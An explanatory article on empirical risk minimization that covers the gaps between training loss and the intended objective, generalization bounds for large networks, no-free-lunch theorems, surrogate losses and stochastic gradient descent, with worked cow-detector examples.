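# Empirical risk minimization: why AI models are trained by lowering average loss, and how far that loss can stand in for what is wanted

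## Loss, risk and the intended objective

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the principle of choosing, from a given class of models, the one with the lowest average error on a set of training examples. This average is called the empirical risk. Statisticians used special cases of ERM long before anyone trained a large neural network, and most of today's AI systems, including chatbots, are trained by procedures that follow it at least roughly. A computer measures the error of the model's outputs on examples, averages the errors, and changes the model to lower the average.

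Developers rarely care about average loss on the training data for its own sake. They want a model that does well on new examples, in situations that may differ from those in the training data, and by a standard that the scoring rule may capture only in part. The average is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that developers optimize in place of what they want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define the alignment problem as the gap between the proxy and the true objective.

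### From examples to empirical risk

An *example* is one item of training data. For a program that detects cows in photographs, an example is a photograph and a label, "cow" or "no cow". A *model* is a function f that turns an input (the photograph) into an output (a guess at the label). A neural network is a model whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called *parameters*, and large networks have billions of them. The *hypothesis class* is the set of all models that training could return. For a neural network of fixed design, it contains one function for every setting of the parameters.

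A *loss function* ℓ scores one output on one example, with lower scores being better. The simplest choice for the cow detector is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one.

Now suppose that the examples come, independently of one another, from a fixed probability distribution P, the *training distribution*. For the detector, P stands for whatever mixture of farms, cameras and weather produced the pictures. The *risk* of a model is its expected loss on a fresh example z from P:

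R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f, z)], z ∼ P

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody knows P. What developers have is n examples, z_1 to z_n, and from these they can compute the *empirical risk*:

R_n(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f, z_1) + … + ℓ(f, z_n)]

Under the zero-one loss, R_P(f) is the probability that the model mislabels a new photograph, and R_n(f) is the share of training photographs it mislabels. ERM returns the model in the hypothesis class with the lowest R_n(f).

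Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, stated the general form as an "induction principle" in which the empirical risk replaces the unknown risk, and the model with the lowest empirical risk is assumed to have a risk close to the lowest available. He acknowledged that this is an assumption, and much of his work concerns the conditions under which it holds. He also observed that older methods were already instances of ERM, and *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) gives examples. With squared error as the loss, ERM becomes the least-squares method for fitting curves, and with the negative logarithm of a probability as the loss, it becomes maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a probability distribution to data.

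In practice, developers often add penalty terms that favour simpler or more stable models, so training lowers the empirical risk plus those penalties. Training also usually stops before it reaches a minimum.

### Three kinds of training

Supervised learning fits the scheme directly. Someone supplies inputs with the right outputs, and the loss compares the model's output with the right one. Examples include the cow detector and supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to reproduce exemplary answers to sample requests.

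Language models begin with *pretraining*, which needs no hand-written labels. Software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, first write the objective as an expectation over all text, then replace it with an average over the text actually collected, which is again maximum likelihood. They show that lowering the expectation brings the model's distribution over text closer to the real one. They also point out that real training data fit this scheme badly. Companies filter web text, remove duplicates, and often repeat training with different proportions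 of prose, code and mathematics to do better on particular benchmarks. The result is not an independent sample from "all text", and the distribution P is partly the developers' own creation.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model acts and is trained on a score for the outcome, called the *reward*, instead of a right answer. A reward is a loss with the sign reversed. For example, a language model might be given a mathematics problem, write a solution, and receive a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua fit this into the same formula by treating the problem as the example and the expected negative reward of the model's attempts as the loss.

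That accounting keeps P fixed, but the loss then depends on attempts that the model itself generates. Each change to the parameters changes what the model writes, and so what is scored. As Baptista and colleagues note, reinforcement learning therefore has to generate new samples at every iteration, which pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning do not. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) describes the difference in terms of contexts. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model how to continue passages from a fixed dataset, while reinforcement learning corrects it on passages it has produced. If we count whole attempts as the examples, P depends on the model and should be written P_f, and the empirical risk is no longer an average over one dataset that stays fixed during training.

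### From empirical risk to the intended objective

Let Q be the distribution of situations in which people use the model. The *deployment risk* R_Q(f) is the model's expected loss over Q, by the same loss function as before. The *intended objective* is what the developers want from the model, whether or not anyone has managed to write it down, and the *intended loss* L(f) is a number for how badly the model serves it. For every model f,

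L(f) = R_n(f) + [R_P(f) − R_n(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)] + [L(f) − R_Q(f)]

The identity is exact because every quantity on the right except L(f) is added once and subtracted once. It doesn't predict anything, but it is useful for tracking the bracketed terms separately, because they have different causes and can be reduced in different ways.

The *estimation gap* is R_P(f) − R_n(f). For example, a cow detector may rely on a coincidence in its training photographs, such as a fence post that appears in many of the cow pictures, and then do worse on new pictures from the same farms.

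The *shift gap* is R_Q(f) − R_P(f). Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a cow detector that relies on grassy backgrounds. It does well on any number of new photographs of cows in fields but misses cows standing on sand.

The *misspecification gap* is L(f) − R_Q(f). Suppose a railway company wants the detector to stop trains from hitting cattle. A missed cow is then far worse than a false alarm, but the zero-one loss assigns 1 to each, so a detector that makes few mistakes on the actual line may still miss too many cows. AI safety researchers often call this mismatch between the loss and the goal a failure of outer alignment, as opposed to inner alignment, which concerns what a model comes to pursue.

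Any of the bracketed gaps can be negative. For example, a detector trained on blurred night-time pictures will probably do better when used in daylight than it did in training. Gaps can also cancel, so a good overall result does not prove that each of them is small. The line between shift and misspecification is partly a convention. The identity changes the distribution first and the standard second; reversing the order would generally give the two gaps different values with the same sum. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua in effect keep them together, since their proxy consists of a loss function and a data distribution. A guarantee about sampling from P applies to the estimation gap but not to the other two.

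Q may also change. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions change what its users do, and so alter the conditions in which the model is used.

Readers who know some learning theory may expect a different decomposition. Maier and colleagues use the standard one, which starts from the best conceivable function and asks why the trained model has a higher risk. *Approximation error* arises because the hypothesis class may lack that function, *estimation error* because a finite sample favours the wrong member of the class, and *optimization error* because the search does not find the minimum. All of these concern performance on the chosen loss, and the intended objective does not enter. In the identity above, a poor search or a class that is too small has no bracket of its own and shows up mainly as a high R_n(f). (Maier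 and colleagues treat all three errors as non-negative. That seems wrong for optimization error, since a search that stops early can return a model with a higher empirical risk and a lower risk.)

### Whether the intended objective is a number

The identity assumes that the intended objective can be written as a number on the same scale as the loss. Maier and colleagues doubt this. They argue that human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases unsettled. People also disagree about what truthfulness or ethical behaviour requires. Even one person rarely has a coherent utility function, a single quantity that all their choices serve to maximize. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which people systematically violate the consistency conditions such a function requires.

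In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2022) allows that there may be no simple fact about what a system should align with. In his account of ordinary training, the objective function approximates what people want and the empirical risk approximates the true risk, so training works on an approximation of an approximation.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have a more practical worry, which is that nobody knows how to express "drive safely and comfortably" in full as a loss function. They propose to replace the single loss with a large family of requirements, each with its own loss function, data distribution and threshold for acceptable performance. In the basic version, the model's score is the probability that it violates a requirement picked at random from the family. Doing even better on a requirement that the model already meets does not improve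 the score, so it cannot make up for failing another. The score is still a number. They object to averaging one loss over one distribution, but could accept a more complicated L(f).

If people have no settled objective, the identity still holds but is less useful. There are then many candidates for L, each with its own misspecification gap, so the gap has no single size. The estimation gap and the shift gap are unaffected, because L appears in neither. The choice of candidate also does not always matter. For example, any sensible version of the railway company's objective counts a missed cow as worse than a needless stop.

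### Three senses of "heuristic"

The word "heuristic" has more than one sense, so calling empirical risk a heuristic for what developers want can be true in one sense and false in another.

A heuristic can be a signal that guides a search. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual training method, repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss on a small random batch of examples. A quantity can guide this search without measuring anything that anyone cares about, as long as it points in a useful direction. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a lesson on policy optimization in its teaching material for reinforcement learning, contains an extreme case. Programmers construct a "loss" whose slope matches that of the negative expected reward, but only at the current parameters and on data from the current model. After one step, the match no longer holds. According to the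 lesson, further steps on the same batch can, and usually do, push this "loss" towards minus infinity while the model's performance collapses. OpenAI therefore warns students not to assume that all is well when the loss goes down, and tells them to watch the average reward. The warning applies to a constructed quantity that is not a loss in the sense defined above. The cow detector's empirical risk under the zero-one loss is the number of errors it makes on the training set divided by n, so a fall in it does mean fewer errors there.

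"Heuristic" can also mean a rule of thumb that often works but has no general guarantee. ERM fits this description only in part. Vapnik proved that low empirical risk implies low risk when there are enough examples for the richness of the hypothesis class. He warned that with too few examples, even a model that makes no mistakes on its training data may have a high probability of error. ERM is also not always the best rule available. In Vapnik's 1991 paper, a neural network that learned by ERM to read digits from US mail had an error rate of 5.1%. Methods that also limited the richness of the class reduced the same architecture's error rate to 4.1% and 3.95%.

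A low empirical risk R_n(f) can serve as evidence that the intended objective L(f) is also low. This inference requires the sum of the three gaps to be small, which neither a good search nor a theorem about sampling can establish alone. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate this with a model that has the lowest possible expected loss over P, so more data or a better search could not lower it further. The model may still violate an important requirement, either because the loss penalizes the violation too lightly or because P gives too little weight to the situations where the requirement matters. The strength of the evidence therefore varies greatly with the task. When the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker does the scoring, a passing score means the theorem has been proved. A detector's low error rate on photographs of meadows is much weaker evidence that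 it will work on a beach.

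## Why an average over examples can predict performance on new ones

Mathematicians understand the estimation gap, R_P(f) − R_n(f), better than the other two gaps between empirical risk and the intended objective. Their guarantees start from the fact, familiar from opinion polls, that a random sample of a few thousand usually resembles the population it came from. Applying this to ERM takes some care, because ERM uses the same sample to choose the model and to score it.

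### One model, fixed in advance

Suppose a railway company buys a finished cow detector f and tests it on n new photographs, which come independently from P. Under the zero-one loss, each photograph contributes a 1 with probability R_P(f) and otherwise a 0. By the law of large numbers, the average R_n(f) approaches R_P(f) as n grows. Hoeffding's inequality adds a rate. For any loss between 0 and 1 and any margin ε,

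Pr(|R_P(f) − R_n(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Let d be the chance of failure that the company will tolerate. Setting the right-hand side equal to d and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − d, the gap is at most √(ln(2/d) / (2n)). For 10,000 photographs and d = 0.05, this is about 0.014. If the detector mislabels 3% of the test photographs, the company can be fairly confident that it mislabels less than 4.4% of all photographs from P. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters in the detector.

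### Choosing the model after seeing the data

ERM uses the training sample to choose the model, so the model is not fixed in advance. In an extreme case, the chosen detector stores all 10,000 training photographs with their labels, repeats the stored label for each of those photographs, and labels everything else "no cow". Its empirical risk is 0, but if half of all new photographs contain a cow, its risk is about one half. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for this detector on a fresh sample, which would reveal the error rate of about one half. It does not apply to the original sample, because that sample was used to choose the detector. The online textbook page *Empirical Risk Minimization (ERM)* describes this "learning by heart" as the natural result of ERM without restrictions, and gives the remedy as restricting the set of models.

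Selection can also mislead when no model memorizes anything. Suppose 1,000 models label photographs by tossing coins, and a developer tests them on the same ten photographs. The chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%. If one does, ERM would select it, though it will be wrong on about half of new photographs.

### A bound for every model at once

The standard solution is to show that the sample is accurate for every candidate at the same time, so it doesn't matter which one ERM picks, or how. Rossi's lecture slides *Empirical Risk Minimization* (2021) give the argument for a finite hypothesis class H with |H| members.

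For any single model, the probability that its empirical risk is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the *union bound*. So the probability that the empirical risk is off by ε or more for any model in H is at most 2|H| exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to d and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln|H| + ln(2/d). Hence, with probability at least 1 − d, every model in H satisfies

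|R_P(f) − R_n(f)| ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/d)) / (2n))

For a million models, 10,000 examples and d = 0.05, ln|H| is about 13.8 and ln(2/d) is about 3.7, so the bound is √(17.5 / 20,000), or about 0.03. This is only roughly double the bound for testing a single model, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

The bound also justifies using ERM to choose a model. The returned model's risk is at most ε above its empirical risk. That empirical risk is no higher than the empirical risk of the best model in the class, which is at most ε above the best model's risk. ERM therefore comes within 2ε, here 0.06, of the lowest risk in the class. ERM needs far fewer examples when some model in the class makes no errors. For a margin of 0.03, Rossi's formula for that case, ln(|H|/d)/ε, gives about 560 examples, compared with about 9,700 from the general bound.

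For a network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, the class has 2 to the power of 16 billion members, and ln|H| is about 11 billion. A margin of 0.03 then requires about six trillion independent examples. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter for spending a training budget well. By that rule, this network would see about 20 billion tokens, and neighbouring tokens are far from independent. The bound is still true, but it is *vacuous*, meaning too weak to rule out performance no better than guessing.

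### VC dimension and structural risk minimization

Counting models also fails for classes with infinitely many members, such as all straight lines that could divide a plane into "cow" and "no cow". Many of those lines label any given set of photographs identically, so we can instead count the different labellings the class can produce. A class *shatters* a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size h of the largest set that the class shatters. Lines in a plane shatter any three points that do not lie in a row, but no set of four, so h = 3. With ten input numbers instead of two, h = 11. For 10,000 examples and d = 0.05, Vapnik's formula then allows the risk to exceed the empirical risk by about 0.10.

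For yes-or-no labels, a finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for ERM to succeed on every possible distribution. According to Rossi, the same requirement applies to every other algorithm when the class is fixed. But the requirement concerns the worst distribution, so a class with infinite VC dimension may still do well on the data people actually have.

A small class, though, may contain no good model. Vapnik's *structural risk minimization* handles this trade-off with a series of classes, each containing the one before. It finds the lowest empirical risk in each class, adds the margin from the bound, and picks the class with the lowest total. One of his examples is weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that developers of neural networks still use. Methods of this kind produced the lower error rates on handwritten digits in his 1991 paper.

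### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

All these guarantees depend on someone choosing a class of models. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the physicist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that some such choice is unavoidable.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the theorems with an example in which someone predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories. Any prediction rule is right every time in exactly one of them, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error of one half, so expecting good oatmeal to continue is no better than expecting the opposite.

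Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average builds in the conclusion, because giving every history equal weight amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make a similar point about data. Real datasets compress easily, but almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random are incompressible. A random string of bits has at most about a one in 500,000 chance of having a description even 20 bits shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertisement clicks into images, trained vision networks on them, and obtained bounds that accounted for most of the networks' performance. This is good evidence that many real problems share a simple structure that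 networks favour, though it does not prove that the next problem will have it.

The No Free Lunch theorems do not contradict the finite-class bound, because the bound limits the gap between empirical risk and true risk, not the true risk itself. If cow labels were coin tosses, every model in a small class would be wrong on about half the training photographs and about half the new ones, so the gap would be tiny but the models would be useless. A low empirical risk from a small class is therefore evidence that the labels are not random. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), ties an algorithm's performance to how well its assumptions match the problems it is applied to. In practice, this seems to mean that every learner needs an inductive bias, and that some biases suit our world better than others.

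### Bounds for large networks

Large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so a guarantee for them has to use something other than the richness of the whole class. The union bound leaves room for this, because it does not require equal treatment of all models. Before seeing any data, we can give each model h a weight w(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow the bound to fail for h with probability d × w(h). The total chance of failure is still at most d. A convenient weight is 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the number of bits needed to describe h in a code fixed beforehand. With probability at least 1 − d, every model then satisfies

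R_P(h) ≤ R_n(h) + √((L(h) × ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n))

The penalty now depends on how briefly one can describe the trained model, even when the class of models is enormous. *PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea to training methods that return a probability distribution over models. Their penalty depends on how far this distribution is from one chosen before seeing the data.

Researchers have used such bounds on neural networks since 2017. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) cites a 2022 result that an image classifier's error rate was at most 40.9% on ImageNet, a benchmark with more than a million photographs. Bounds for language models came later. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), the best guarantee for the small model GPT-2 was that its top guess for the next token is wrong at most 96.17% of the time,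 compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The compression needed for this guarantee also badly damaged the model. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reproduces a sample of its writing that begins "he the startedt at its, the a more be power and-".

That 2024 paper obtained better bounds by counting tokens instead of documents, which allows milder compression. Finzi and colleagues improved the method with an inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. In their worked example, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has an empirical loss of about 2. The gap is at most about 1.8, so the bound on the loss is about 3.8, while random guessing would give about 11. A loss of 2 corresponds to choosing at random among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among about 45. The guarantee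 is therefore much weaker than the measured performance but still much better than guessing.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds so far for billion-parameter language models. It describes a model by its training instead of its parameters. A "student" model generates candidate texts, a "teacher" trained on real data selects which of them the student learns from, and the description records only the selections. This description takes about one bit per parameter. For models trained with a sensible balance of size and data, it grows more slowly than the model does, so the guarantee improves with scale. The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher. Even at one bit per parameter, the simple formula above would need about 400 billion independent examples to bring a billion-parameter model's margin down to 0.03.

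Guarantees become much tighter when the starting model is fixed and training changes it only slightly, because only the change then has to be described. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) adapted models that classify chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. In their most compact setting, 80 bits describe the entire change to a model with 8 billion parameters. For 80 bits, the simple formula gives a margin of about 0.19 with 792 examples and 0.01 with 300,000. On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 examples, their compact method guaranteed error rates of at most 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the model. Standard fine-tuning had test errors 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower, but its guarantee was too loose to be informative.

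Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the approach to reinforcement learning, where the model writes the text that the reward scores. They treated each example as a problem together with the random numbers used in writing an answer. Neither depends on the model, and together they fully determine the answer a given model writes. For a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and 9–51% above that of the model before training.

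None of these bounds beats a test on fresh examples, where 10,000 examples give a margin of error of 0.014 whatever the model's size. The bounds are useful when labelled data are too scarce to set some aside for testing. They also help explain why large networks generalize at all, which a test score cannot do.

### The premises

Every guarantee above assumes that the examples are independent draws from P. Photographs often violate this assumption because they are taken in bursts. If 10,000 pictures consist of 100 scenes with 100 nearly identical frames each, they provide little more information than 100 independent examples, and the margin for a million models rises from 0.03 to about 0.3. Text has the same problem, since each token depends on those before it. Finzi and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only how the loss would change if each token were drawn afresh while the text before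 it stayed the same. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model on the same 100 million tokens several times, the training loss kept falling, but the guarantee was best after about one pass.

The guarantee requires a loss that is bounded and chosen without looking at the sample. The negative logarithm used for language models has no upper limit, so researchers create one by mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions. The model can be trained on a different loss from the one in the guarantee, because the bound holds for every model in the class, however it was found. For example, Zhu and colleagues trained their database model on a reward with three levels and gave a bound for plain accuracy.

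P must also stay the same. For the safety judges of Lamb and colleagues, P includes the chatbot whose answers they classify, its instructions and the mix of user requests. A change to any of these requires recomputing the guarantee on new data. Chatbot developers routinely make such changes, so I expect this premise to fail first in practice.

The one-model formula holds for a test set only if nobody has used that set to build or choose the model. If developers prepare 1,000 models in advance and pick the one with the best test score, the finite-class bound applies with |H| = 1,000, and 10,000 test examples give a margin of 0.023 instead of 0.014. If they design each new model based on earlier scores, they must count every model they might have built. Even if they learn only whether each attempt beat the previous best, 1,000 attempts allow up to 2^1000 possibilities, and the margin grows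 to about 0.19. That is the worst case, and Goldblum and colleagues cite evidence of little overfitting to the test sets of popular benchmarks. Test examples that leak into the training data are more dangerous, since a model that memorized them would get a perfect score.

### Minka's objection

In *Empirical Risk Minimization is an incomplete inductive principle* (2000), the statistician Thomas Minka makes the more basic complaint that ERM uses the loss function but ignores whatever we know about how the data arise, and so "only covers half of the story". He adds that ERM is equivalent to Bayesian decision theory with a particular prior. A Bayesian starts with beliefs about P, updates them on the data, and picks the model with the lowest expected loss. That expected loss equals the empirical risk if the updated beliefs give each training example probability 1/n and everything else zero, but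 hardly anyone believes that about the world.

Ignoring such knowledge can make predictions much less accurate. Suppose measurements are spread evenly over an interval one metre wide, and the task is to find its centre, which is the best single prediction under squared error. ERM returns the average of the measurements. With 100 of them, the average is typically off by about 3 centimetres, while the midpoint between the smallest and the largest is off by less than 1 centimetre.

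Sterkenburg and Grünwald's account of ERM suggests a reply. They treat ERM as a procedure with two inputs, the data and a class of models, and prior knowledge enters through the class. One can reasonably expect ERM only to do as well as possible relative to that class, and the bounds show that it nearly does, whatever P is. The midpoint has no such guarantee. If the measurements cluster at one end of the interval, the midpoint settles on the wrong value however many measurements there are, whereas the average still approaches the best prediction.

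This is a reply to the objection that ERM is arbitrary, but it leaves ERM incomplete. The incompleteness matters most for large networks, which can represent so many functions that choosing this class of functions rules out few of them. Much of the inductive bias must therefore come from elsewhere, including how the training algorithm searches for a low loss.

### If the estimation gap were zero

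Even with unlimited independent photographs from P, so that R_P(f) equalled R_n(f), the railway company would still face the shift gap and the misspecification gap. More data can help with the shift gap if they come from the setting where the model will be used. Zhu and colleagues point out that labelled examples from that setting bound the model's risk there to within a Hoeffding margin, provided the model was chosen without using them. The company could collect 10,000 labelled photographs from its own line and estimate R_Q(f) to within about 0.014. This works only if the company knows where the detector will be used and conditions there don't change afterwards.

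Scoring more photographs with the same loss will not close the misspecification gap, because a larger sample only measures that loss more precisely. Language models have a similar problem. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds concern how well a model predicts the next token in existing text, and that the quality of what it writes may be more relevant. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose testing models on held-out requirements, which applies the sampling argument to the standard itself, but somebody still has to supply the requirements.

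## Why the search is done by stochastic gradient descent

ERM specifies which model to return but not how to find it. When the model is a straight line, y = ax + b, and the loss is squared error, a formula gives the best a and b directly. But no such formula exists for neural networks, so developers have to search, and nearly all of them use some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

### Why exact minimization is out of reach

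The simplest search is to try every candidate. Cotra illustrates this with noughts and crosses in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*. A computer could list every possible strategy, play them all against one another and keep the one that wins most often. This method soon becomes impractical as the class of candidates grows. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* that there are about 10^21 ten-character strings over a 128-character alphabet. A network with a billion parameters has vastly more possible settings.

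A large class can still be searched quickly if a method can skip most of the candidates. The formula for the straight line, for example, handles infinitely many at once. But for the zero-one loss, which counts errors, there is good reason to think that no fast method works in general, even for *linear classifiers*. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results, and answers "cow" if the total exceeds a threshold.

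*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) shows that even when a very accurate linear classifier exists, it can be hard to find one that does slightly better than guessing. Suppose each photograph comes with a list of yes-or-no features, and the rule "cow if features 3, 8 and 21 are all present" labels 99% of the training photographs correctly. A linear classifier can express this rule exactly. Yet finding a linear classifier that gets even 51% right is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Giving every photograph the more common label already gets at least 50%. The proof turns a puzzle known to be NP-hard into training examples, so that any linear classifier that beats guessing would reveal part of a solution to the puzzle. Earlier proofs had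 shown hardness only for much higher accuracy, such as a score within a factor of 84/85 of the best possible.

This result concerns the worst case. If some linear classifier makes no errors, a computer can find one quickly, and Feldman and colleagues note that efficient methods also exist when the wrong labels are scattered purely at random. The result also applies only to methods that must return a linear classifier. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) reports that no NP-hardness results were known for methods that may return any kind of model, though cryptographic and similar assumptions imply that the problem is hard for them too.

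NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. The conjecture was still open in late November 2026. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his confidence in it at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long such problems must take to solve, then raised it to 96% when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

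### Surrogate losses

The error count is also hard to minimize step by step. Changing one weight slightly usually doesn't change any photograph's label, so the count stays the same and doesn't show whether to raise or lower the weight. Developers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, which falls smoothly, or at least gradually, as the model's output moves towards the right answer.

Let the label y be +1 for "cow" and −1 for "no cow", and let the model output a number f(x) whose sign is its guess. The *margin* m = y × f(x) is positive when the guess is right. Two common surrogates are

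hinge loss = max(0, 1 − m)

logistic loss = ln(1 + exp(−m))

The logistic loss is the two-label case of *cross-entropy*, the loss that language models use for predicting the next token. Both surrogates are convex, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards. For a linear classifier, the average surrogate loss is also convex in the weights, so a search that goes downhill cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one.

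This is the first point in training where a convenient quantity replaces the wanted one. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when the replacement is harmless. Consider photographs so blurred that 70% of those that look a certain way show a cow. If the model gives them all the score s, its expected hinge loss on them is

0.7 × max(0, 1 − s) + 0.3 × max(0, 1 + s)

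The lowest value is 0.6, at s = 1, while any score of zero or below gives at least 1. Minimizing the hinge loss therefore leads to the answer "cow", which also minimizes the error rate. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss *classification-calibrated* if, for every probability other than one half, a score with the wrong sign always gives an average loss above the minimum. They prove that a convex loss has this property exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at m = 0.

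The hinge and logistic losses both pass this test. A loss that equals exp(−2m) for margins m up to 0 and exp(−m) for larger margins fails, because it has a kink at zero. If 40% of the photographs of some type show cows, the score that minimizes this loss is exactly 0, which doesn't favor either label.

For calibrated losses, Bartlett and colleagues also bound how far a model's error rate can exceed the lowest possible error rate. With the hinge loss, this excess is at most the amount by which the model's expected hinge loss exceeds the lowest possible expected hinge loss. A model within 0.02 of the best hinge loss is therefore within 2 percentage points of the best error rate. With the exponential loss exp(−m), which the older method AdaBoost uses, being within 0.02 of the best loss only guarantees an error rate within about 20 points of the best.

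These results assume that the model can be any function. In a restricted class, minimizing even a calibrated surrogate can produce a poor classifier. Suppose the model can only multiply x by one weight, f(x) = wx, and the training data are nine photographs of cows with x = 1 and one photograph without a cow with x = 20. Any positive w classifies nine of the ten correctly. But the average hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.05, which gets nine of the ten wrong, because at w = 1 the distant example alone would have a loss of 21. *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015) states more generally that linear classifiers found through convex surrogates are not necessarily optimal. Large networks can represent many more functions, so this problem probably affects them less.

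A surrogate can also help with generalization. Bartlett and colleagues point out that some classes of models are too rich for any uniform guarantee about the model with the fewest training errors, but still allow a guarantee about the model with the lowest average surrogate loss. They also wrote in 2006 that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks. Neural networks have since come back. Cross-entropy is convex in a network's outputs but not in its parameters, so the argument that convexity rules out false valleys doesn't apply to them.

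### The algorithm

Cotra introduces SGD as an improvement on a cruder local search, which starts with random parameters, tries several small random changes, and keeps the best one. With billions of parameters, trying enough random changes takes too much computation. SGD instead calculates which small change lowers the loss most. It uses the *gradient*, a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed the same. Moving every parameter against its entry in the list lowers the loss if the step is small enough.

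The algorithm repeats three operations:

1. Draw a random batch of B training examples.
2. Compute the gradient g of the average loss on the batch at the current parameters w.
3. Replace w by w − ηg, where η is a small positive number, the *step size* or learning rate.

The second operation relies on *backpropagation*. A network computes its output layer by layer. Backpropagation starts from the loss and goes through the layers in reverse, using the chain rule of calculus to get each layer's derivatives from those of the layer after it. One backward pass produces the whole gradient and takes only a few times as much computation as producing the output. Estimating the gradient by changing one parameter at a time would take a billion evaluations of the loss for a network with a billion parameters.

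The batch gradient is usually not the gradient of the empirical risk, but it is right on average. If we draw an index i uniformly from 1 to n, each example has probability 1/n, so

E[∇ℓ_i(w)] = (1/n) × [∇ℓ_1(w) + … + ∇ℓ_n(w)] = ∇R_n(w)

Here ∇ℓ_i(w) is the gradient of the loss on example i. The average gradient over a batch of B such examples has the same expectation, so the batch gradient is an *unbiased* estimate of ∇R_n(w). If every example is new to the model, as in a single pass over the data, the batch gradient is also an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the risk R_P.

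The computation needed for a step depends on B and the size of the network, but not on n. With a million examples and batches of 100, SGD takes 10,000 steps in the time that ordinary gradient descent needs for one. Larger batches give less noisy gradients, but the typical error shrinks only in proportion to the square root of B, so a batch 100 times as large gives a gradient ten times as accurate. Developers still use batches of more than one example because computer chips can process many examples at once efficiently.

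### Two steps by hand

In this example, the model is y = wx, the loss is the squared error (wx − y)², and w starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is 2(wx − y)x, as in the worked example for straight lines in LIMSWiki's *Stochastic gradient descent*. Each batch contains one example, first (1, 2) and then (2, 4).

On the first example the model predicts 0 instead of 2. The derivative is 2 × (0 − 2) × 1 = −4, so the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.4.

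On the second example the model predicts 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 instead of 4. The derivative is 2 × (0.8 − 4) × 2 = −12.8, and the new weight is 0.4 + 1.28 = 1.68.

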